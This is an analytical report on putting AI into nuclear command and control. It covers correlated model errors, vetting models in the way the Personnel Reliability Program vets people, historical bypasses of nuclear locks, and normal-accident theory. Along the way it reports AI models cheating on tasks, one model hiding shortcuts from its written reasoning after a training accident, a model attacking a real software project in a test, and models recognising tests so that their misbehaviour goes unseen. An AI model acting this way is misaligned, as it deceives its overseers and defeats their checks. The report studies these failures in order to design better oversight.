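The model halves each analyst's error rate, so it would look successful in a trial that tested analysts one at a time. But both analysts are wrong together 32 times as often. The true increase would probably be smaller, because people's errors aren't fully independent even without the model. If a tenth of the analysts' original errors had a shared cause, joint errors would be about three times as common with the model.

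An experiment on aircrews suggests that a second person offers little protection against bad automated advice. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely as individuals to follow an automated instruction that contradicted their other information, and to miss a problem that the automation hadn't pointed out. Training about automation bias reduced the first kind of error but not the second, so a warning center couldn't rely on training to help its staff catch attacks that its model had missed.

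The last row of the table suggests a better arrangement, in which one analyst uses the model and the other works from the sensor data. They would have to record their judgments before comparing them. This takes longer, and if there is no time for it, the command shouldn't claim to have two independent judgments.

Ordinary software can cause the same problem. If one program decoded a launch order and displayed "valid" to both officers, they could turn their switches together without either having checked the order.

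### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Two models could also check each other, with people acting only when the models agree. Software engineers have long used a similar method called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same job and the system takes the majority answer. The method works best if programs written separately also fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at universities in Virginia and California each wrote a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight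 and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a California program failed on all the same tests, so using the second program to check the first would have caught none of those failures.

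Many of the shared mistakes were subtle errors in geometry. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification and suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs.

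*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used the original specification, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many made the same mistake, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

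Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very bad program accounted for more than half of all failures by individual programs, and the other two programs in a group can easily outvote a single bad one. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

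### How often models share mistakes

Models that answer questions directly also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Some of this overlap may come from wrong answers that would fool people too.

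More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A program office could have bought both models believing that they provided two independent checks.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that forecasting errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. It compares this with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, though that figure comes from separate research. One of the models, GPT-4o, is also well out of date.

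More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's score of 90.5%.

A warning question may have only two possible answers, which makes agreement between two models even less informative. If both misjudge a satellite launch, they will both call it an attack.

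Using one model twice is worse than using two different ones. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much voting among three AI-written programs improved reliability. Voting achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed when the programs came from different models, but only 27% when one model wrote all three. Varying the instructions made little difference, so telling a second copy of a model to act as a skeptical inspector probably wouldn't make its failures independent of the first copy's.

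Disagreement between programs is more useful than agreement. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which ran two separately written programs to control parts of its wings and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Like the two-person rule, these designs let either party stop the process. But a warning center can't safely default to stopping, because dropping an alert could mean missing a real attack. It would have to send the disagreement to people who can examine the sensor data themselves.

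### When an extra check reduces safety

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure. The argument has three parts:

- **Common-mode error.** An addition can itself cause the failure it was meant to prevent, as when a new guard turns out to be a thief.
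- **Social shirking.** People make less effort when they think somebody else is watching.
- **Overcompensation.** People who feel better protected take bigger risks.

Shirking by itself can cancel the benefit of a second check. Suppose a careful inspector working alone misses one fault in 1,000. If two inspectors each rely on the other and so miss one in 20, they will both miss one in 400, even if their misses are independent.

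Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards, unlike spare parts, affect one another's performance. Bunn thought this applied to almost any decision about how many people to assign to a safety task. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that the logic is consistent, but not how often real guards behave this way.

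The argument also applies to a model that watches a vault alongside two technicians. Even though it replaces neither of them, it can add risk. The technicians may watch each other less closely, and their commander may approve riskier work because the cameras are on. The model also brings a network connection and software updates into a room that had neither. Before keeping it, the unit should stage errors with the model on and with it off, and compare how many the technicians catch.

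### Designing checks that fail differently

Knight and Leveson argued from their result that engineers shouldn't leave diversity to chance. Hardware designers work out how parts could fail together, then change the design to prevent it. For example, one of a warhead's two strong links responds to human intent and the other to the conditions of flight.

A warning center could apply the same idea by giving its two checks different evidence, such as infrared images and radar. It could also pair a neural network with ordinary code, or with a person who hasn't seen the network's answer. If it must use two models, it should choose them by how rarely they fail together, regardless of brand. In tests by Nogueira and colleagues, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the pair whose failures overlapped least. They achieved 59% of the possible improvement from voting among three programs, well above the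 average of 44% but still far from independence.

Engineered diversity also needs evidence, because there is no physical reason to expect two models to fail independently. Testers have to count how often the two fail together, which takes as many trials as showing that a single component meets the same failure limit.

Those trials should include many extreme cases. Nogueira and colleagues found that 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary inputs, and 72% did so on inputs at the limits of what the programs had to handle. Two models tested mostly on ordinary inputs could therefore look more independent than they would be in a crisis.

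## Vetting models as the Personnel Reliability Program vets people

The two-person rule works only if both people are fit for the job, so the Pentagon vets them through the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). A model that works near nuclear weapons or the command system needs vetting too. The PRP is a good place to start because it has decades of published results, including some serious failures.

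The program certifies only people. Its rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022. The department, now called the Department of War, still listed that version as current in July 2026. Its official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, also includes a separate manual from December 2024 on testing AI-enabled systems.

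### How the program works

The PRP covers military personnel, civilians and contractors who work with nuclear weapons, the nuclear command system or nuclear material. People in "critical" positions, such as pilots, missile crews and the staff who prepare targeting materials, have both access and technical knowledge. People in "controlled" positions, such as crane operators, have access but no technical knowledge. The program does not cover clerks and cooks.

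A certifying official, usually the unit's commander, judges each candidate's reliability from medical records, the personnel file, drug tests, a personal interview and a background investigation that is repeated every five years. Candidates need sound judgment, emotional stability, the ability to work in an emergency and "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty".

Observation then continues for as long as the person holds the job. Supervisors and peers watch for changes, and the official can see medical, police and credit records. Members must report their own problems and one another's. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) warns that failing to do so may cast doubt on their own reliability. If someone goes unobserved for more than 60 days, such as during a deployment, the Air Force checks their records for that period and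 interviews them before they return to duty.

An official who has doubts about a person can suspend them for up to three months, and can extend the suspension to a year, without starting permanent removal, which is called decertification. A second official must approve decertification. Officials must decertify a person for drug trafficking or for losing a security clearance. They must also do so after "loss of confidence by the certifying official", even if nobody can show the person did anything wrong. The Department of the Air Force says removal is not a punishment, but forbids commanders to remove people solely to avoid risk.

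### What the removals reveal

The Stanford physician Herbert Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, compiled the program's yearly figures.

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

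Officials decertified about 66,000 people from 1975 to 1990, 30% of them for drug abuse. Abrams attributes the falling rate mainly to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. The program is now far smaller, partly because the Air Force moved its security forces into a separate program. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) counted 10,603 members at the end of 2016.

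A removal rate doesn't show how well the vetting works. A rate of 3% could mean that 3% of the members were unreliable and the program caught them all, or that 6% were and it caught half. It could also mean that many of the people removed were reliable. The 1990 figure counts people officials had found and removed, some of them just for a poor attitude, and nobody knows how many unstable people remained. It therefore doesn't support Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were in the nuclear forces at any one time.

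Removal totals can also mislead because they include administrative removals, such as those for retirement or late paperwork. The *Personnel Security Assurance Program*, a study of a similar Department of Energy program from 1992 to 2000, found that most removals were administrative. Generally fewer than 5% of each year's removals involved conduct that cast doubt on someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability.

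The clearest evidence of missed cases involves people connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. In January 1989, a Marine guard there shot himself in a guard tower. Over the next year, according to official accounts, three other men who had held PRP certification killed seven people. Recent reviews of the men's records had found nothing to justify removing them.

But people around them had noticed warning signs. One of the killers drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, and none of this reached his superiors. The guard had talked about suicide, but his fellow servicemen thought he was joking. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) cites a Pentagon official who said that reports from peers were "rarely a factor" in alerting supervisors. The rules didn't yet require such reports, but a draft revision did.

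Abrams wanted a physician to examine every candidate and also recommended standard psychological tests. France already gave its nuclear personnel a written psychological test and re-examined them twice a year, while Britain had no special screening for them. The current American manual still relies mainly on medical records and requires further medical evaluation only if the records are inadequate.

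The program also appears to have excluded some people wrongly. In early 2016, the Air Force reviewed 3,167 security personnel whom the program had removed or turned away, and found 2,628 of them, or 83%, eligible. Not all of the earlier decisions were mistakes. GAO explains that some people may have recovered from medical problems, and that the Pentagon had dropped some of the old grounds for exclusion, such as poor job performance after hypnosis. Still, the result suggests that many capable people had been out of the program longer than necessary.

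Until the 2015 manual, officials had to remove people temporarily as soon as they received information that appeared to justify decertification. Reviews in 2014 found that the program was too complex and its inspections so intrusive that units focused on passing them instead of on reliability. The new manual ended automatic removal and left the decision to the commander. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but it depends on the commander's willingness to remove people. Abrams had found that commanders who were short of staff sometimes used mentally unstable people for short-term duties.

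### Building the counterpart for a model

A command could begin by classifying the model's job as it would a person's. A model that prepares target data would hold a critical position, because the manual classifies people who do that work as critical. So would a model whose failure alone could nearly disable the command system. The command should also keep such positions to a minimum and review them every year, as the PRP requires for people.

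**Background check.** For a model, this is a record of where it came from and how its developer trained it. The record should list the sources of the data, any other models whose output went into the training, the behavior that training rewarded, and everyone who could alter the weights. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) shows why the record matters. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts less often, and the share it left unmentioned more than tripled. Anyone who read the reasoning without knowing about the accident might have thought the model had improved.

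Investigators vetting a person can check their story with banks, police and former employers. For a commercial model, the developer writes nearly all the records, so the government's contract with the developer should let government investigators see the original training logs and question the developer's staff.

**Interview.** The officers who will depend on the model should test it on its actual job, using cases its developer hasn't seen. They can't rely on the developer's reputation. *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), a comparison of AI agents by the security company Gray Swan, found that the agents' rates of cheating on tasks ranged from under 1% of runs to over 60%. The rates for two of Google's models differed by a factor of almost eight.

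Even the best rate would be poor for someone in the PRP. A model that cheats on 0.8% of its tasks and completes 1,000 tasks a day would cheat eight times a day, and a commander would probably remove a technician for much less. But Gray Swan didn't test nuclear work, so a model's rate there could be higher or lower.

Asking a model about its values isn't enough to vet it. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a model from Anthropic attacked a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute later replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, uninvolved person didn't make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. An interviewer would have approved of that answer, so the evaluation has to measure what the model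 does.

**Peer observation.** Monitoring may work better for models than for people. Software can record everything a model does, while a coworker may keep quiet to protect a friend. But someone has to read the records and know what counts as a problem. In 1992, GAO found that 6 of the 54 personnel files it checked at one site showed drug use before military service but didn't explain why officials had accepted those people. A command should therefore list in advance the events that staff must report, such as model output that describes checking a source the model never opened. It should also require a written reason whenever an official decides to keep a model after such an event.

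The Air Force's 60-day rule would also apply to models, but with a much shorter limit. If a model has run for even a day without monitoring, staff should review the unmonitored work and test the model again before they rely on it.

The duty to self-report works poorly for models. A model's admission that it skipped a step is useful, but Google's accident shows that the lack of an admission is not evidence that the model followed every step.

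The program's rule on loss of confidence suits models well, because engineers often can't explain why a model made a mistake. An official should be able to suspend a model on suspicion alone, and a second official should review any permanent removal.

This works only if the unit can manage without the model. Otherwise the commander will be tempted to keep using it despite doubts about it, just as short-staffed commanders kept people they had doubts about. An enemy might also provoke strange behavior in the model so that the command switches it off when it is most needed. Units should therefore practice working without it.

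### Where the analogy fails

If vetting misses a serious flaw in a model, every copy in every unit has that flaw, whereas a second person probably wouldn't share a flaw missed in the first.

Dumas (2001) argues that giving responsibility to a group doesn't by itself protect against error, illness or malice. A group of identical copies is an extreme case of this. But models avoid some causes of unreliability that Dumas lists for people, including boredom, drinking and isolation. Copying also helps testers, who can put one copy through thousands of simulated emergencies and apply what they learn to all the others, which nobody could do with a launch officer.

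When people in the Personnel Reliability Program move to another nuclear job, their new certifying official must interview them, but their record goes with them. A model's record and test results apply only to the version that produced them, so the command should treat an updated model as a new candidate. It should treat new instructions or tools as a transfer to another job, which requires another evaluation.

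Updates will be hardest to refuse in a crisis, when a developer may offer an urgent fix. The PRP has faced similar pressure. Abrams noted that its rules in the 1980s described it as a peacetime program whose procedures might be impractical in war, so unscreened people might end up handling weapons. A command should decide in peacetime which updates it would accept without full vetting, and what work it would take away from a model that received one.

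**A model may recognize a test.** Researchers call this evaluation awareness. In the UK AI Security Institute's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than the original model, but their outputs more often described the situation as a test. Their better behavior could reflect better values, better test detection, or both.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes nine tests out of ten. Testers will measure a rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that estimate without bringing it closer to 5%.

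People also behave better when they know someone is assessing them, and missile crews have cheated on their exams. The PRP has one check that is much harder to fool. The Air Force drug-tests its military members every year, and behaving well during the test doesn't change the result. No test for a model is as dependable yet, though tools that examine its internal activity might eventually provide one. For now, testers can build test cases from real work, mix them with live tasks and check whether the model behaves differently on the two. A large difference would be good grounds for suspending the model.

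**A model has no private life in which warning signs could appear.** The PRP looks at debts, arrests, drinking and family crises because trouble often shows up there before it affects someone's work. The warning signs at Bangor included drinking and talk of suicide, which had nothing to do with technical skill.

The closest substitute is the model's record with other customers. Millions of people may use a commercial model, and some will notice and report odd behavior long before a nuclear command would see it. If the government used a separate model for nuclear work, an enemy couldn't study it in public, but the government would lose most of those early warnings. It could recover some by using the same frozen version for ordinary work in its own offices, where staff would have many chances to notice problems but the public couldn't use it.

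## Fitting locks that operators will not defeat

Vetting lowers the chance that someone near a weapon will misuse it, and a coded lock should stop anyone the vetting missed. American weapons have had such locks, called permissive action links (PALs), since the early 1960s. But conscientious officers have made nuclear safeguards useless because the safeguards seemed to get in the way of the mission. Operators will feel the same pressure to defeat the safeguards around an AI component.

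### From a safety switch to a presidential order

The PAL grew out of a safety device that Sandia's engineers wanted for nuclear demolition charges. A warhead can sense that it is in flight, but a charge on the ground has no comparable signal to detect. Donald Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had invented a switch that closed only after receiving a set series of pulses, which could take the place of the flight signal. Stevens recounts that two colleagues described the switch to Harold Agnew at a routine briefing in 1960. That December, Agnew toured the European bases with a congressional committee that was worried that American custody of the weapons assigned to allies was too loose. Agnew saw that the same switch could keep anyone from using a weapon without a code from higher authority.

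According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy also wondered whether control of these weapons "actually conformed to law", and he halted further shipments until plans for PALs were under way. On June 6, 1962, he ordered locks for all nuclear weapons sent to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. The order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), does not cover missiles based in the United States.

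Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had listed four things a lock might do, each harder than the last:

1. Stop a single mentally ill person.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Stop American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or a country that seizes it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would deal with the first and deter the third. The fourth required a weapon that would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock, and nobody had developed one. Kennedy chose the largest of five options. It cost about $23 million, and Wiesner expected crews to finish installing the locks by August 1964.

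### What a coded lock does

Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) describes a permissive action link (PAL) that needs two codes at nearly the same time, so that no one person can supply both. The first electromechanical version used four-digit codes, which allow 10,000 combinations, and later versions use six or 12 digits.

Most later versions also lock the user out after a few wrong tries. If a six-digit lock allowed, say, five tries, a guesser would have a one-in-200,000 chance of opening it, whereas a guesser with unlimited tries would eventually succeed.

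Disabling a captured weapon took longer to work out. In the early 1960s, troops about to lose a site were supposed to blow up the weapons with charges fastened to the casings, which would have scattered plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission later had Sandia develop a far more tamper-resistant lock based on work at Livermore. *Permissive Action Links* quotes a designer who thought bypassing a PAL should be like "performing a tonsillectomy while entering the patient from the wrong end". Even so, the Department of Defense defines use control as measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, so a lock that only holds until guards arrive still meets the definition.

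A lock does not help if the person it should stop already has the code. Wiesner told Kennedy that any level of command could hold the code, including the American officer guarding the weapons. If that officer held it, he wrote, the weapons would be as ready as they had been without locks, but they would also be no better controlled.

### Why the services resisted

Three committees studied the idea in 1961, and some of the studies concluded that good guarding made locks unnecessary. The services also objected to Sandia's name for the device, "prescribed action link". They insisted on "permissive" instead, presumably because they wanted the name to suggest that they were being allowed to act, not instructed how to.

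The military's main objection was that locked weapons might not always work when ordered. According to Common Dreams' *Almost Everything Dr Strangelove Was True* (2014), a senior Air Force general warned that locks would let knowledgeable enemy agents "dud" the entire Minuteman force. The Joint Chiefs of Staff trusted strict discipline instead.

The objection had some basis. Blair (2014) describes secret studies, obtained by the journalist Eric Schlosser, which all found that a few Soviet weapons could kill the American leadership and destroy its means of sending launch orders. A force that needed a code from those leaders might then be unable to fire. Wiesner replied that a code can be sent wherever a launch order can, and that any real control requires an order to get through. That answers most of the objection, but it doesn't cover a commander who is cut off after the president has delegated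 authority to him.

Wiesner had assured Kennedy that the locks wouldn't make weapons less reliable, but the batteries and chargers for the PAL equipment then caused problems in Europe. Stevens remembers extreme resentment among the troops, which eased only after two Sandia engineers went there and worked through the problems with them.

### The report of eight zeros

The best-known story about defeated nuclear locks concerns the launch-enable code on Minuteman missiles. Kennedy had ordered a different kind of lock, the PAL, which is part of the weapon and blocks arming. The launch-enable code works on the missile, which ignores launch commands until a crew has enabled it. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling to cocking a pistol. The code can stop a crew from launching without authority, but it would not protect a warhead that thieves had removed from its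 missile.

Blair (2004) wrote in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* that Strategic Air Command (SAC) had "quietly decided" to set the Minuteman locks to all zeros. He recalled that the launch checklist told crews to check that nobody had dialed in any other digit. Blair thought SAC worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock interfering with a real order. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, believed he had personally seen to the locks, and said he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" when Blair told him about the zeros.

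Blair called these locks PALs, which has confused the story ever since, and retellings added more errors. Gizmodo's *For 20 Years the Nuclear Launch Code at US Minuteman Silos* (2013) counts 50 missiles, but that was only one squadron in a force of 1,000. The 20 years can't be right either, since the first Minuteman went on alert in October 1962 and Blair dates the change to 1977.

When Congress asked about the reports, the Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM", as quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

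Blair (2015) responded by citing the 1973 technical manual, which had the code switches set to 00000000 "under normal conditions", and the launch checklist, which had no step for entering anything else. A 1978 edition added a step for inserting an unlock code. According to SAC's official history for 1977, the change came about because SAC wanted to let one of the two officers sleep on duty. It first had to end the launch center's ability to launch on its own, by "removing the launch enable code from the LCC" (the launch control center). A new panel would then enable the missiles only with a code that arrived in the launch order.

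The history is the strongest evidence, because SAC's historians wrote it decades before the dispute. It describes SAC removing the code from the launch centers, so the code must have been there before. Until then, a crew needed nothing from outside to enable its missiles, and Blair was right on the point that matters for safety.

Two of his other claims are less certain. The 1973 manual refers to a "secure code" that the panel passed on when a crew member turned a switch. The zeros may have been that code, or only the panel setting that released a different code. If they were only the setting, the Air Force's sentence could be literally true, but it would still have misled Congress because the panel pictured in its reply was the newer type.

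Blair's documents also don't show who chose the zeros, or why. According to National Park Service records, he served in the Air Force between 1972 and 1974, so he couldn't have seen the decision himself. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) shows that in August 1963 the department was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding on locks for the missile. SAC may have defeated a lock that McNamara ordered, or it may have run a system that nobody had yet required to have a working lock.

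### Four keys in one room

Airmen bypassed an earlier Minuteman safeguard during the Cuban missile crisis. The system required launch commands from two launch centers, but in October 1962 Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had finished only one. Hallsell (2021) recounts in *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* that SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, told the wing to find a way to launch its first ten missiles anyway. Colonel Burton Andrus's airmen altered the one center so that a double crew could turn four keys there. The first missile went on alert on October 27. Andrus later said that years in SAC had convinced him that professional airmen could outsmart any weapon system.

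As precautions, the wing had engineers inspect the system for the risk of an accidental launch and had crews lock the silo lids shut, so that a missile that fired by accident would explode in its silo. If a real launch order had come, a maintenance team would have had to go out, reconnect the explosive charges that blew the lids open, and drive away quickly.

The change still required the same number of people but no longer separated them. One persuasive officer or one intruder could control four people in a room more easily than two centers miles apart.

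Connor, in *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, reported Sagan's finding that officers had "jerry-rigged" the missiles so that they could launch them independently, and that someone altered the evidence in a later investigation to keep higher authorities from learning of it. Hallsell, the wing's own historian, doesn't mention altered evidence. But the two accounts are compatible, because SAC's headquarters could have asked for the workaround and people lower down could still have hidden the details from investigators.

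### Why careful people do this

Nobody in these episodes seems to have wanted an unauthorized war. Sagan's chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* attributes them to "goal displacement", in which members of an organization fix on a narrow measure of success and lose sight of the wider purpose. SAC could count missiles on alert every day, but it had no way to count the unauthorized launches that a lock had prevented.

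Operators experience a lock's delays far more often than its benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that a lock delays 20 drills a year and would stop an unauthorized launch once in 1,000 years. An officer on a four-year posting would sit through 80 delays and have about a 0.4% chance of being there when the lock stopped such a launch. From that experience, the officer could learn that the lock is a nuisance but almost nothing about whether the force needs it.

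Sometimes the workaround is official. Stevens describes how the Air Force prepared to keep B61 bombs on alert in Europe on aging F-4 fighters, which couldn't send the unique signal that opens a strong link. Stevens wanted the loading crew to send the signal as late as possible, when they entered the PAL code. The Air Force instead chose to bypass the strong link when the crew loaded the bomb, leaving every alert aircraft less safe.

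The 1977 change also led to a workaround. The enable code from outside made it safer for one officer to sleep, as long as nobody could get in. Business Insider's *The Door Between Terrorists And Secret Launch Codes Reportedly Left Ajar* relays an Associated Press report that officers had left the blast door open while a crewmate slept, although the rules allowed sleep only with the door shut.

### The same pressures on AI safeguards

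Confirmation steps are the AI safeguard most likely to become as useless as the all-zero launch codes, because operators can defeat them without touching any equipment. Suppose an officer has to approve 300 messages a day that a model has drafted, and one in 1,000 contains a serious mistake. Reading each message for 30 seconds takes two and a half hours, while clicking "approve" after two seconds takes ten minutes in total, and on most days nothing bad happens. Within a few weeks the officer approves every message, and the step protects no better than a code that everyone knows.

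Operators will openly ask for filters to be removed, and many of these requests are reasonable. A commercial model that refuses to discuss nuclear weapons is of little use to a nuclear planner. If the filter wrongly blocks 2% of 1,000 requests a day, the commander could hear 20 complaints a day, or about 7,300 a year, while the filter stops perhaps one dangerous request in that year, which nobody notices. It would be better to permit the specific topics that planners need and keep the rest of the filter than to switch it off, which is the easy response. It would also be better for someone outside the unit that complained to make the decision.

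The 1996 Department of Defense manual requires a unit to have its equipment certified again after a significant modification, before it resumes operations. A command should treat the removal of a filter or a confirmation step as a significant modification, even if it means changing only one line in a settings file.

Urgent exemptions are harder to refuse because some are justified. The same manual defines an emergency as an unexpected situation in which an accident, natural event or combat makes people or equipment unavailable, and which may require immediate action. A war fits that definition, but a late delivery schedule doesn't. Wartime is also when a mistake by a warning model would do the most harm.

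Malmstrom's silo lids suggest granting an exemption only if whoever removes one barrier adds another. If a command suspends the second check on a model's alerts, for example, it could also disconnect the automated feed and have a person pass on each alert by telephone. The exemption should end on a fixed date unless a senior officer outside the unit renews it.

### Making the workaround less tempting

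SAC accepted a working enable code when it got something it wanted in return. According to Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, letting one officer sleep was part of a program that cut Minuteman crew numbers by a third. Designers of AI safeguards could look for similar trades. For instance, a unit that keeps complete logs of its model's work might get fewer inspections.

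The 1977 design also removed most of the conflict with "always", because the enable code came in the same message as the order. A crew without the code therefore had no order to launch. An AI planning tool could similarly require a number printed in the tasking order before releasing a plan. An officer with a genuine task would already have the number, and anyone else would have to ask for it.

Stevens explains that a safety device should open as late as possible, but a use-control lock should open soon after the order arrives. Any trouble with the lock then shows up while there is still time to fix it. An AI tool should likewise request authorization at the start of a job. If it requires a supervisor's password in the last ten seconds, the supervisor will be tempted to write the password on the console.

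Confirmations should also be rare. If the officer with 300 messages had to confirm only the ten that change a plan, the same two and a half hours would allow 15 minutes for each. Something would have to check that the other 290 are harmless, and ordinary software can do that if the messages follow a fixed format.

Finally, the safeguard has to fit the equipment and the operators' daily work before anyone depends on it. The F-4 crews had no good option because the bomb's safety device had arrived without the aircraft equipment needed to operate it.

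### What an inspector could look for

Workarounds leave traces, though most of the traces have innocent explanations too.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| A code or setting has not changed in years | It was right the first time | Ask who last reviewed it, and when |
| Approvals take less time than reading would | The items are trivial | Plant a few serious errors among them |
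| Nobody complains about a burdensome step | The designers did well | Watch people do it on a busy day |
| A temporary exemption keeps being renewed | The original problem persists | Ask what the unit has done to end it |
| Equipment or software differs from the certified version | An approved repair or update | Compare it with records the unit can't edit |

A calculation can make the second sign more precise. If one draft in 100 is wrong, an attentive officer who catches 80% of the wrong drafts should reject about four in 500. The chance that this officer would approve 500 in a row is 0.992⁵⁰⁰, or about 2%.

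Checking that people follow the written procedure isn't enough. The zeros were in the Minuteman manual, so an inspector who compared a crew's actions with its checklist would have found nothing wrong. It would have been more useful to ask what the crew needed from outside the launch center to enable a missile. Before 1977, the crew needed nothing. For a learned component, the inspector could ask what one operator would need from anyone else to send the model's output straight to the next system.

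The inspector should ask the same question of the most senior official who relies on the safeguard, and compare the answers. By Blair's account, McNamara and a Minuteman crew would have answered differently.

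## Checking how failures could combine across the command system

A lock secures one device, vetting screens one person, and certification checks one program. A command system can still fail when every device, person and program passes, because of how they affect one another.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of such failures after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted.

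Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little chance to stop, wait or try something else. A university is complex, but its problems unfold slowly enough for people to sort them out. Engineers can prepare for failures in a dam, despite its tight coupling, because its parts affect one another in familiar ways. In a system with both properties, small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw and cause damage before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if they are rare. Extra safeguards may not help, because they add parts that can also interact. Sagan's warning about redundancy comes from this argument.

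The American NC3 network has over 200 components, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. Two hundred components make 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. The components in most of these groups never interact, but there are too many groups for any test program to try them all and find the ones that do.

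### Organizations that rarely fail

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts thought Perrow had overlooked organizations that run dangerous, complicated systems and almost never have a disaster. Their group studied air traffic control, a California electricity grid and flight operations on U.S. Navy aircraft carriers, and their work became known as the high-reliability school.

The carriers were the most surprising case. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes crews of mostly young sailors who land jets on a moving deck among live bombs. Almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so. Rochlin and colleagues think this turnover is partly why the crews succeed, because everyone is always teaching or learning and nobody gets complacent. Any sailor on deck who sees a danger, even the lowest-ranking, must halt flight operations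 without asking permission. Sailors aren't punished for halting them wrongly, and are often praised publicly when they were right.

This is good evidence that people can manage such a system, but weaker evidence about why they can. The researchers chose organizations that were already succeeding, so they couldn't compare them with similar ones that had failed. The closest comparison was a carrier that had lost two weeks of pre-deployment training because the Navy wanted to save money. The crew coped, but at visibly greater risk. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the researchers studied particular units, which may not be typical of their organizations. Also, unlike a flight deck crew, which practices its real job every day, a nuclear command can only rehearse a nuclear war.

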